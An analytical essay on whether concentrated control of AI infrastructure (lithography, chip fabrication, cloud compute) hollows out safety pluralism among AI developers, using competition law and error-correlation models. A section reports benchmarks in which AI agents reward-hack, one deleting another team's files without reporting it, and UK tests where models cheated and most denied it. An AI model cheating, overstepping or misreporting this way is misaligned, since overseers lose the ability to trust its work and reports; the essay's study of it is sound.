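# Whether Exclusive Control of AI Infrastructure Undermines Claimed Safety Pluralism

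## The question, the AI supply chain and the argument in outline

Safety pluralism is a state in which several actors can each make, keep and act on different judgments about AI safety. Several AI developers say they pursue safety in different ways and so check one another, and outside observers say the same. On this view, if one company overlooks a danger, another that tests its models differently may catch it. This assumes that the companies judge independently, but many of them rely on the same chips, data centres, models and governments. Whoever controls one of these can attach safety conditions to its use, and a company that cannot do without it may have to accept them.

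Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is a convenient case. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the company's own safety commitments. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

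Claude, however, runs largely on other companies' machines. Cloud providers own the data centres and the chips, and Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). All of them compete with Anthropic in AI. Google also rents from a competitor. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, now earns more than half its money renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

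*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs", and they could learn enough about Anthropic's operations to shape their own strategies. They have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. The risks in the prospectus are commercial ones, about capacity and trade secrets. But suppose that one of the three made a rule about Claude's behaviour a condition of continued service. Some of Anthropic's compute contracts run for as long as 20 years. The question is whether Anthropic could refuse and, if it could not, whose safety policy Claude would be following.

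Anthropic has some ways to limit its dependence on individual suppliers. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists hardware from Amazon, Google and Nvidia on which the company trains and runs Claude, and Forlini describes software, developed over years, that spreads the work across chips and clouds. Anthropic has also begun a programme, Anthropic Direct, under which outside partners will run data centres for it alone. That would reduce its dependence on the big cloud providers, though Google and Amazon are among the largest sources of potential financing for its infrastructure.

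### From lithography machines to app stores

A layer is one stage of the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines an actor as upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient as downstream. *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025) also covers most of the physical part of the chain. It is a background note for the competition committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

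A computer chip does its calculations with transistors, which are microscopic switches, and a chip with more of them can calculate more. Lithography machines lay down the circuit patterns on silicon. The newest chips need patterns so fine that only machines using extreme ultraviolet light can make them, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells such machines. Its older rivals Nikon and Canon have not managed to build a working equivalent. (ASML is not quite the beginning. Chips also need refined minerals, and one country produces almost all of the world's gallium.)

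ASML supplies its machines to chip fabricators. Foundries are fabricators that make chips to other companies' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, whose technology was used in 99% of the world's AI accelerators in 2024. After fabrication, TSMC or a specialist company packages the chips, which involves cutting them apart, mounting them in protective frames and testing them. AI chips also need fast memory, most of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

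The foundry supplies the next layer with finished accelerators, chips suited to performing many calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of them but does not manufacture any. It also wrote CUDA, the software that lets programmers make full use of its chips, so a customer who has built everything around CUDA cannot easily switch to another firm's chips. Google and Amazon design accelerators too, but have typically rented them out only through their own cloud services.

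Data centres turn accelerators into usable computing power, or compute. They hold thousands of chips and supply the electricity, cooling and fast connections that let the chips work as one machine. Cloud providers rent out this compute over a network. The largest are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, while smaller firms such as CoreWeave sell only AI compute. Model developers use compute for training, which produces a new model from a vast body of data, and for inference, which runs a finished model each time a user asks a question. A developer that loses its data centre therefore cannot run its existing models or train new ones.

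All this produces frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Their developers mostly sell access rather than copies. An application, such as a tool that summarises medical records, sends a request over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and receives the model's answer, while the model stays on machines that the developer runs. The application maker depends on the developer much as the developer depends on the cloud. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary arguing for open access to AI, reports that when OpenAI changed the interfaces to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications faced a costly migration.

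The last layer is app distribution, which consists of the app stores, operating systems and browsers through which finished applications reach people. Apple and Google run the main phone app stores, and each reviews the apps it carries and can remove them. The scarce resource in this layer is a route to customers, whereas the earlier layers supply components or services. Developers depend on it in much the same way, because an application is of little use to them if nobody can install it.

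Companies often work in more than one layer of the supply chain. Google designs accelerators, rents out data centres, develops the Gemini models and runs an app store. ASML, near one end of the chain, holds a stake in Mistral, a French model developer near the other. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that large American technology firms work across all five of the layers they distinguished, according to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*. So a supplier that attaches a safety condition often competes with the customer it applies to, and the customer may reasonably question the condition's purpose.

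Cen and colleagues have tried to map the whole AI supply chain. Starting from 36 model providers, they ran automated searches of news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who supplies, funds, owns or competes with whom. Their map covers about 9,700 organisations. It is a good guide to who depends on whom, but a much poorer one to the conditions of that dependence, because public documents leave out private deals, where one would expect to find safety conditions.

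### The argument

A bottleneck is a layer of the AI supply chain, or a facility within that layer, that others need and cannot replace in the time they have. Exclusive control is one actor's power to grant, restrict or end others' use of a bottleneck. That actor is the controller, and the actors that need access are its dependants. A safety term is a condition of access that the controller justifies as a way to prevent harm, whether it writes the condition into a contract, builds it into the technology or only announces it. The argument has four premises.

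1. Some layers of the AI supply chain are under exclusive control.
2. A controller can impose safety terms that its dependants cannot refuse.
3. Those terms replace the dependants' own safety judgments and do not merely add to them.
4. Safety pluralism requires that several actors can make and keep different judgments.

Exclusive control therefore undermines the claim of pluralism. If six developers each publish a safety policy, there is nominal pluralism. Effective pluralism is the number of developers whose safety judgments are independent, and if all six operate on one controller's terms, that number may be one.

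The argument works only if there are fewer controllers than developers who depend on them. If six developers each rented from a different controller with its own strict rules, they would still follow six different judgments, though the controllers would be making them. If the six rented from only three controllers, they would follow at most three judgments wherever the controllers' terms apply.

A harder problem is that the first two premises have to be true of the same layer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage and found it modest for cloud services and models but extreme upstream, where lithography has a single supplier, ASML. If ASML wanted to regulate what a model may tell people about pathogens, the condition would have to pass through TSMC, Nvidia and a cloud provider to the developer, and each company on the way would have to enforce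 it. A cloud provider can act on its customer directly, but the customer might switch to a competitor. Governments complicate this picture because they can affect companies far down the chain in one step by forbidding an upstream firm to sell to particular buyers.

Akimitsu's account of leverage helps explain how suppliers can impose terms that dependants cannot refuse. An upstream input is usually a small share of the final product's cost, so a higher price hardly matters downstream, but losing the input altogether is dangerous. The same distinction applies to safety. A developer facing a surcharge for keeping its own safety policy could pay and carry on, but one facing disconnection has to comply or find another supplier before its compute runs out. The Brookings commentary goes further, arguing that a gatekeeper to computing power can determine whose models compete. It makes a better case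 that this could happen than that it does, since its only worked example, the GPT-3.5 change, concerns migration costs, not safety.

The premise about replacement is the most open to doubt. Some safety terms set a floor, the least safety that a dependant must provide. For example, a cloud provider might require customers to test whether their models help with building weapons. A customer that already tests more thoroughly can still follow its own judgment. Other terms set a ceiling, which forbids the dependant from being stricter than the controller wants. A requirement that a model serve every lawful request, for instance, replaces the judgment of a developer that would have refused some of those requests.

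Safety judgments do not all lie on one scale from lax to strict, so floors do not always add to a developer's own judgment, and ceilings do not always replace it. For example, one developer holds that publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, is safer because outsiders can then inspect the model. Another holds that keeping the weights secret is safer because nobody can then strip out the safeguards. A controller that forbids publication will describe its rule as a floor, but the rule replaces the first developer's judgment about what is safer.

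The last premise is close to a definition, and a critic could propose a weaker one. Perhaps pluralism only requires that developers publish different policies and learn from comparing them. Dependence would then do little damage until a controller used its power. Under the stricter definition, that power may matter even while unused, because a developer whose policy lasts only as long as the controller tolerates it is not clearly able to keep that policy.

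### Loss of pluralism and loss of safety

If the argument succeeds, it shows that the developers' safety judgments are less independent than they look, but leaves open whether AI is less safe as a result. Someone could accept every premise and welcome the conclusion because they think one careful controller would protect safety better than a dozen developers of mixed quality. Akimitsu cites a view that points in this direction, from Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argued that compute is unusually governable, partly because its supply chain is so concentrated. On this view, anyone who wants to enforce safety could use the same bottleneck that threatens pluralism. Someone could also consistently think that pluralism among developers is real and that it is dangerous, since it leaves each of them free to be reckless.

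A toy calculation shows how much the two questions differ. Suppose five developers each misjudge a certain hazard one time in five, independently of one another. If one correct judgment protects everybody, because whoever spots the flaw can warn the rest, harm requires all five to be wrong. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If one mistaken release is enough to cause harm, the chance of harm is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If a single controller with the same error rate decides for all of them, the chance of harm is 20% in both situations. Replacing the five developers with one controller therefore makes harm hundreds of times more likely in the first situation and cuts its likelihood by more than two thirds in the second.

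Real judgments are never fully independent, and a controller may be wiser or more foolish than its dependants, so the figures indicate a direction at most. They do show that the two questions need different evidence. Whether pluralism is hollow can be judged from contracts, substitutes and the time it takes to switch supplier. Judging whether hollowness is bad requires knowing the kind of hazard and how good the controller's judgment is.

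### What competition law can contribute

There is little experience with disputes over safety terms in AI, but competition law has long dealt with a similar problem, namely when the owner of something indispensable must share it and on what terms. Two of its ideas fit the AI case closely. An essential facility is one that rivals need, cannot reasonably duplicate, and may in some cases claim access to. FRAND, short for fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, describes the terms on which holders of patents essential to a technical standard promise to license them. Economists add foreclosure, the use of control over a bottleneck to deny downstream rivals access to it. In applying these ideas, courts have had to decide what counts as indispensable, when a harsh offer amounts to a refusal, and who settles the terms if the parties cannot agree. The same questions arise in the argument about pluralism.

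Competition law is an imperfect fit because it protects competition, not safety. An owner that charges a rival developer double for the same compute may well break the law without affecting the rival's safety policy. Conversely, a controller with no AI models of its own could impose one detailed safety code on every customer. It would shut out no rival and would treat its customers as even-handedly as a FRAND promise demands, but the code would erase the differences between their safety judgments.

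Competition law also has limited reach. Jackson and Hogg found that competition authorities in OECD countries had taken little enforcement action on AI infrastructure by late 2025, and Akimitsu argues that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are under foreign or state control. Where a court can act, it can order a company to admit a rival to its data centre, which gives the rival computing power. But the order may not settle whether the rival can run a stricter or looser safety policy than its host.

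## What safety pluralism is and how to tell whether it is real

Officials and developers rarely use the term "safety pluralism". They talk about diversity, competition and second opinions, and it takes some care to work out what they are promising.

### The claims

The most explicit claims come from the American military. In May 2026 the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, agreed with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. In its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the department promised "a diverse suite of AI capabilities" and an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning that it could leave any supplier. It also said that American leadership depends on "a thriving domestic ecosystem of capable model developers". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, explained in Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’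 rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", Anthropic, with which it had since fallen out over military uses of Claude.

Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that the department repeated the promise on X in June, saying it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" and that its personnel would get the same "diverse suite". Personnel can already choose between versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT on the department's own platform. The Air Force Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, calls this a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion".

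All of this is diversity of supply, which protects the department if a supplier fails, raises its prices or refuses. Refusing is also how a developer acts on a safety judgment that its customer dislikes. If one company refuses a use of its model, the department can ask the next, so the refusal only stops the use if every supplier refuses. Having more suppliers can therefore leave each developer with less power to act on its own judgment. There is also less variety than the eight names suggest, because the list includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle alongside developers that depend on their chips or data centres.

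In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for a Georgetown University research centre, Corrigan (2025) argues for diversity on grounds closer to safety. He warns that without varied competitors the American industry could become a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical products with the same blind spots. He thinks the market already shows some of these traits, because its leading companies have all spent years building ever-larger language models. So he treats pluralism as something policymakers still have to create.

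The heads of the AI companies mostly offer rival theories of the danger, several of which appear in Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, that would test models before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta worried more about a few gatekeepers controlling AI, and argued for open models and broad access. These disagreements are real, but a standards body or a mandatory test would also bind the proposer's rivals, so Hassabis and Amodei are each arguing for one rule for everybody. The disagreements also do not follow company lines. More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition that month for tools to slow development down, and OpenAI, which sells closed models, backs investment in open ones.

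Anthropic has come closer to arguing for pluralism itself. It and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and in a passage that VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic wrote that no single research team can explore "the full space of productive evaluation ideas."

### Values, methods, checkers and vetoes

Four different things can be plural here, and a controller can destroy one of them while leaving the others alone.

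Developers have plural values when they disagree about which harms matter and how much benefit justifies a risk. Zuckerberg fears gatekeepers and Amodei fears capabilities that nobody can contain, and this is at least partly a difference in values. A ceiling such as a duty to serve every lawful request would override such differences, but each dependant could still train, test and monitor its models in its own way.

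Plural methods are different techniques for reaching the same end. Safety researchers want several because every technique fails under some conditions, and another may work where the first one fails. They call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques, or ways of keeping AI systems from causing harm, against seven ways in which such techniques can fail. Dung and Mai point out that if all the techniques failed under exactly the same conditions, using several would add no protection. Five developers that relied on the same technique would have this problem even if they disagreed about everything else.

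Checkers, such as the AI evaluation organisation METR, look for faults in a model or in a developer's reasoning about it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of part of what Anthropic had written about the dangers of its own models. The review drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, though it adjusted some wording after Anthropic's comments. METR expects different terms for its future reviews. METR counts as one of Anthropic's checkers, but under the terms of this review it could tell the public only what Anthropic allowed. A controller could similarly restrict a whole group of dependants by forbidding them to show their models to outsiders, without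 changing their values or methods.

Vetoes are also separate from checks, because a checker can find a danger without being able to stop it. In June 2026, according to press reports that Roytburg summarises, Amazon researchers got Anthropic's new model Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities and reported the finding to the White House. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline, though it considered the flaw minor. Amazon acted as a checker and the government held a veto, so Anthropic's own judgment no longer settled whether its model could be released.

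How vetoes combine also matters. If several bodies can each block the same model, one correct judgment protects everybody, as in the favourable case of the earlier toy calculation. Competing developers are normally in the other case, where a single mistaken release does the harm, because they can publish a warning about a rival's model but cannot withdraw it.

### The effective number of judges

Nominal pluralism is easy to count, but estimating effective pluralism requires knowing how correlated the judges' errors are. Statisticians have a simple formula for this.

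Suppose that *n* labs each estimate how dangerous a model is. Their errors all have the same variance, *s*², and the average correlation between two labs' errors is *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they move in lockstep. The average of the *n* estimates then has an error variance of *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent estimates would have an error variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges who would do as well as the *n* real ones:

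*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For five labs with *r* = 0.1, the denominator is 1.4 and the effective number is about 3.6. With *r* = 0.6, the denominator is 3.4 and the effective number is about 1.5. Adding labs helps little once their errors are correlated, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

| Average correlation | Effective number, 5 labs | Effective number, 50 labs |
|---|---|---|
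| 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The formula assumes that the labs are equally accurate and that somebody averages their estimates. It also leaves out any error that every lab makes to the same extent every time. If all five labs underrate every danger by the same amount, their remaining errors may still be unrelated, and the formula would then give a count of five independent judges even though they share the same bias.

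An average is also the wrong thing to look at if the worry is a rare disaster that any one lab could have caught. Reliability engineers, who ask how often all the safeguards on a machine fail together, use a common-cause model for this. Each check misses a share *q* of flaws. A share *b* of those misses comes from a cause that defeats every check at once, such as a blind spot in a test that all the labs use, and the remaining misses are independent. The chance that three checks all miss a flaw is then roughly

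*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)³

If each check misses 10% of flaws and *b* is 0, then 0.1% of flaws get past all three. If *b* is 0.1, the common cause alone lets 1% through, and the total is about 1.1%, eleven times as many. A fourth check would hardly lower the total, since the common cause would still let 1% through. Halving *b* would nearly halve the total.

The two models can give very different impressions of the same situation. In this example the correlation between any two checks is only about 0.09, so the effective-number formula gives 2.5 judges out of three. That is a small loss for someone estimating an ordinary risk, but someone counting on at least one lab to notice a rare flaw has lost most of the protection that three independent checks would have given.

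The common-cause model has its own simplifications. It assumes that a cause defeats either every check or just one, so it cannot represent a blind spot shared by two labs out of three. It also assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find and that nobody is searching for the shared weakness, as an attacker would. Finally, someone has to supply a value for *b*, which cannot be inferred from a list of companies or their published policies.

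### How far the models differ

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted something another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

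The 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 8.0%, and a third, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Counting companies is therefore a poor way to count kinds of behaviour. Two models from Google differ by almost 55 percentage points, whereas the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic differ by about three, and the margins of error are wide enough to make even that gap uncertain. (For Opus 5.5 the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.)

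The spread does not prove plural safety judgments, though. Google presumably did not adopt one safety philosophy for Gemini 3.8 Flash and another for Gemini 4 Neon. Independence also depends on overlap, which the rates don't measure. Two models that each cheat in 8% of runs may do so in the same scenarios or in entirely different ones. Test design may also explain some of the spread. Anthropic warns that different rates in its own audits "might partly reflect" the auditors' failure to find the setup most likely to trip up a particular model.

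Comparing models across hazards gives better evidence of real variety. Faisal reports that the ranking reverses when Gray Swan tests prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test. Developers whose models are weak against different hazards can at least learn from one another.

The British government's results on cheating itself look more uniform. The UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, at rates between 7.8% and 14.1% (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of them would not admit it when asked. Two companies that talk a great deal about safety but differ on how to achieve it produced models with much the same fault.

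### Whether models make the same mistakes

Researchers worried about shared errors before chatbots were common. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the subject to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who studied what happens when many decision-makers adopt the same scoring rule, which they called algorithmic monoculture. Each decision-maker may benefit from adopting the rule, but society can still end up worse off than with noisier, independent judges because the failures coincide. Later work by Bommasani and colleagues suggested that sharing components, such as a base model or training data, makes the problem worse. Accurate models need not agree, since many tasks have numerous equally accurate models that give conflicting answers about particular people.

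Language models have nonetheless converged. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models using multiple-choice results for 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will naturally agree on right answers. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%.

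Models from the same company agreed more, but on the smaller leaderboard this added only about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy added about 5.5. On the larger leaderboard, the company mattered more than accuracy. On both, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, regardless of who built them, which weakens the hope that pluralism will grow as competitors improve.

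Kim and colleagues also used models to grade other models. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they had made the same mistakes and marked them correct, and they were particularly generous to models from their own company. A developer that uses another company's model to grade its own therefore gets some independence, but less than it might expect. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview anywhere, but about 20% received none. As in the common-cause model, adding firms stopped helping quite early.

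Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. With three forecasters, the formula gives an effective number of about 1.2. The correlation probably exaggerates the models' dependence, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, Spiro cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, and the people on the site that supplied the questions were far more accurate than any of the three models.

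*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market of ten agents that all ran on the same model. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone. By these figures, the three companies' models in Spiro's study were no more independent than the ten copies of one model in this study. The two studies measure error differently, so I would not rely on the comparison, but it suggests that using models from different companies can add little independence.

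*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) examines which kind of difference between models protects against shared failure. The researchers collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair of models' answers compressed together, on the theory that answers produced in similar ways share structure. Pairs that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten unrelated sets of test questions. When the researchers held the measure fixed, differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared errors. Groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but two developers' models can evidently express different views and still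 tend to make the same errors.

All such figures depend on researchers' choices. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement changes with the baseline for independence and with the models and questions compared. Two models that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions by chance, but only if every question is equally hard. If some questions mislead every model, part of the agreement comes from the questions. A defender of pluralism could therefore honestly report that five labs are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, while a critic could honestly report 1.5.

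These studies also measure how models answer questions, whereas safety pluralism concerns how developers decide what is safe. The 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models comes closer to that. VentureBeat reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, generally resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that OpenAI's o3 came out better aligned than a Claude model. A developer whose tests can favour a competitor's model is exercising its own judgment, at least on that occasion. However, neither company gained a veto over the other, and the exercise required both to consent.

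### Hard cases

Suppose five labs are free to write any safety policy they like, and four copy the fifth's because it is good and costs nothing to adopt. The labs can still make, keep and act on different judgments, so they meet the definition of safety pluralism. But if the four copied without checking, the effective number of independent judgments behind the five policies is one. Both can be true because the labs have kept the ability to differ but are not using it. Any of them can depart from the policy as soon as it finds a fault.

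A reader who compared the five policies could not tell these labs from five that had each studied the evidence and reached the same conclusion. Real policies raise a milder version of this problem. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes companies' plans for managing severe risks as sharing several core components, in line with a common set of commitments. Plans with the same components can still use different thresholds and tests, so their resemblance proves little. Anyone who blames a controller for the resemblance has to show that the labs would have differed without one.

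Now suppose the law sets one minimum for all five labs, such as a compulsory test for help with biological weapons. The labs can still do more than the law requires, but not less, which is the law's purpose. If each lab runs the compulsory test alongside its own, the law has added a check, and the labs remain five separate judges. If each drops its own tests and relies on the compulsory one, all five miss the same flaws. In the common-cause model, *b* goes to 1, and five labs with a 10% miss rate together miss 10% of flaws, as one lab would. A legal minimum can therefore reduce effective pluralism without forbidding any further tests, because meeting it takes less effort than thinking further. That is a reason to watch what labs do beyond the minimum, but only a weak reason to oppose having one.

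The hardest case is one in which five labs have different policies but all rent their infrastructure from one provider that has never intervened. Judged by their records, the labs are independent, and *r* may well be close to 0. The provider's unused power may have changed nothing, as a defender of pluralism can fairly argue, but the labs might already be writing their policies with the provider in mind, and outsiders would not see the stricter or looser policies they abandoned. Even if the labs are not doing this, past data can show only the causes of failure that have already operated. The provider is most likely to intervene during a crisis, when the labs disagree with it about something important, and its judgment could then suddenly replace theirs.

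Safety pluralism requires that actors can keep their own judgments, so whether it is real depends on whether a lab that refused the infrastructure owner's demands could move to another provider before its models went offline. Anthropic had a similar unused power to veto METR's review, but readers can take that into account because METR disclosed it. Labs that rent infrastructure may have signed contracts that forbid them to disclose such terms.

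## When control of a layer is exclusive

Whether a lab could leave its provider in time depends on how long the move takes and what it costs. The figures people usually quote about the AI supply chain measure market share, not the time or cost of switching.

Market share measures past sales, which can be a poor guide to how much power a company has over its customers. A cloud provider with a tenth of the market can have complete power over a customer that runs everything on its machines if no other provider has machines to spare, while a company that sells 80% of a product may have hardly any power over customers who could get the same thing elsewhere next month. Jackson and Hogg warn that the shares they report may not correspond to markets as economists define them, and that a large share can result from innovation.

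Two companies can also agree to deal only with each other without having exclusive control of a layer. There may be many substitutes, and the companies can cancel the agreement when it no longer suits them. Such a contract matters here only if it blocks access that someone who depends on the layer would have needed. Ordinary dependence, which every company has, is also different from exclusive control. If a developer's payroll provider dropped it, the developer would face a month of disruption and then find another.

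### The replacement test

A usable test of exclusive control is whether the dependant can replace the facility, at tolerable cost, before the controller could end its access. If it can't, the controller has exclusive control over that dependant, though perhaps not over others. Competition lawyers use a similar test to decide whether a facility is indispensable.

The time before access ends depends on the technology as well as any notice period in the contract. A cloud provider can switch off a customer's machines remotely, whereas a chip the customer has bought keeps working after its maker stops selling. Replacement time covers finding new capacity, rewriting software and moving data. A cost is tolerable if the dependant would rather pay it than change its safety policy. The test therefore depends on how much the dependant cares about its policy. This seems reasonable because a developer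 that drops a safety policy to save a trivial sum can't really blame its supplier.

Some arithmetic shows how the test works for a developer with several suppliers. Suppose the developer needs a share *u* of its present compute to keep its models running for customers, and uses the rest for training, which it can postpone. One supplier provides a share *s*. During the notice period the developer can add a share *a* from other suppliers. It can lose the first supplier and keep serving its customers if

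*s* ≤ (1 − *u*) + *a*

If *u* is 70% and *a* is 5%, the limit is 35%. A supplier of half the developer's compute could then make it choose between complying and turning customers away, while a supplier of a quarter could not. The supplier's share of the whole cloud market does not appear in the formula. It matters only indirectly, because a market with few suppliers makes *a* smaller. (Postponing training isn't free either, since competitors will go on training.)

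### Seven layers

The shares below come from Jackson and Hogg, who drew on sources from 2024 and 2025. The verdicts come from applying the replacement test.

| Layer | Reported share | Control | States that can command the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML: all | Exclusive | Netherlands, United States |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC: 90% of the most advanced chips | Exclusive for now | Taiwan, United States |
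| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix: over 50%; most of the rest Samsung and Micron | Shared by a few | South Korea, United States |
| Accelerators and their software | Nvidia: over 80% of graphics processors for AI | Contestable for the largest developers, often exclusive for small ones | United States |
| Cloud capacity | Amazon, Microsoft and Google: over 60% together | Shared by a few | United States |
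| Frontier models | No comparable figure | Contestable for most uses | United States, China |
| App distribution | No comparable figure | Shared by two companies, and close to exclusive on iPhones | United States, and the states where the stores operate |

ASML's customers have no other supplier to switch to, however much notice they get. But if ASML refused to serve a fabricator, production wouldn't stop immediately, because fabricators keep the machines they buy. The fabricator would first lose the ability to expand, and could go on making chips until its machines needed parts or repairs that it couldn't get elsewhere. ASML also relies on its own suppliers. It has bought some of them, including makers of its light sources, and it owns 24.9% of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts. The Dutch government licenses exports of the machines, and the US government also has a say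 because they contain American technology.

TSMC's control is exclusive over a year or two but perhaps contestable over five. Samsung, the second-largest foundry, has built leading-edge capacity aimed at the custom accelerators that big technology companies design for themselves. Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States after a $32 billion investment. But data centres take years to build, and fabrication plants take longer. Chip designers also cannot send the same files to a different foundry, because their design software works with development kits that each foundry issues for its own process.

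An accelerator designer that lost SK Hynix as its source of fast memory could turn to Samsung or Micron, but switching has become harder. Industry standards used to make different suppliers' memory very similar, but the standards are struggling to keep pace, and customers such as Nvidia have turned to custom versions.

Whether Nvidia has exclusive control of accelerators depends on the customer. Google can train Gemini on chips of its own design. OpenAI has a supply deal with AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, and *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that it also has a deal for 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips (data-centre capacity is measured by the power it draws). These companies could probably survive losing Nvidia, though it would hurt them. A small developer whose code depends on Nvidia's CUDA software is in a worse position. Nvidia estimated in 2023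 that four million developers used CUDA. Substitutes have grown where access to Nvidia's chips was uncertain. In China, where restrictions have complicated their use, Huawei had an estimated 28% of the accelerator market in 2025, against Nvidia's 54%.

Cloud capacity looks more open, since a customer unhappy with one big provider can try two others, Oracle or a group of newer firms, but these may not have free machines. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It drew on internal company documents and public reports. Late in 2023 developers were waiting months to rent accelerators on the major clouds, and one told reporters that it was "literally not possible to get access"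 without an existing contract or payment in advance. One cloud provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that they were short of AI capacity. Late in 2025, Jackson and Hogg found that demand still often exceeded supply.

Moving also takes time. OpenAI reportedly had to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, as part of the companies' first partnership in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still doing so 17 months later. OpenAI's supplier had not threatened to disconnect it, and a company under that threat would presumably move faster. But OpenAI's operations were also tiny compared with today's, so a move now could take more or less time. Leaving a cloud may also mean paying egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out.

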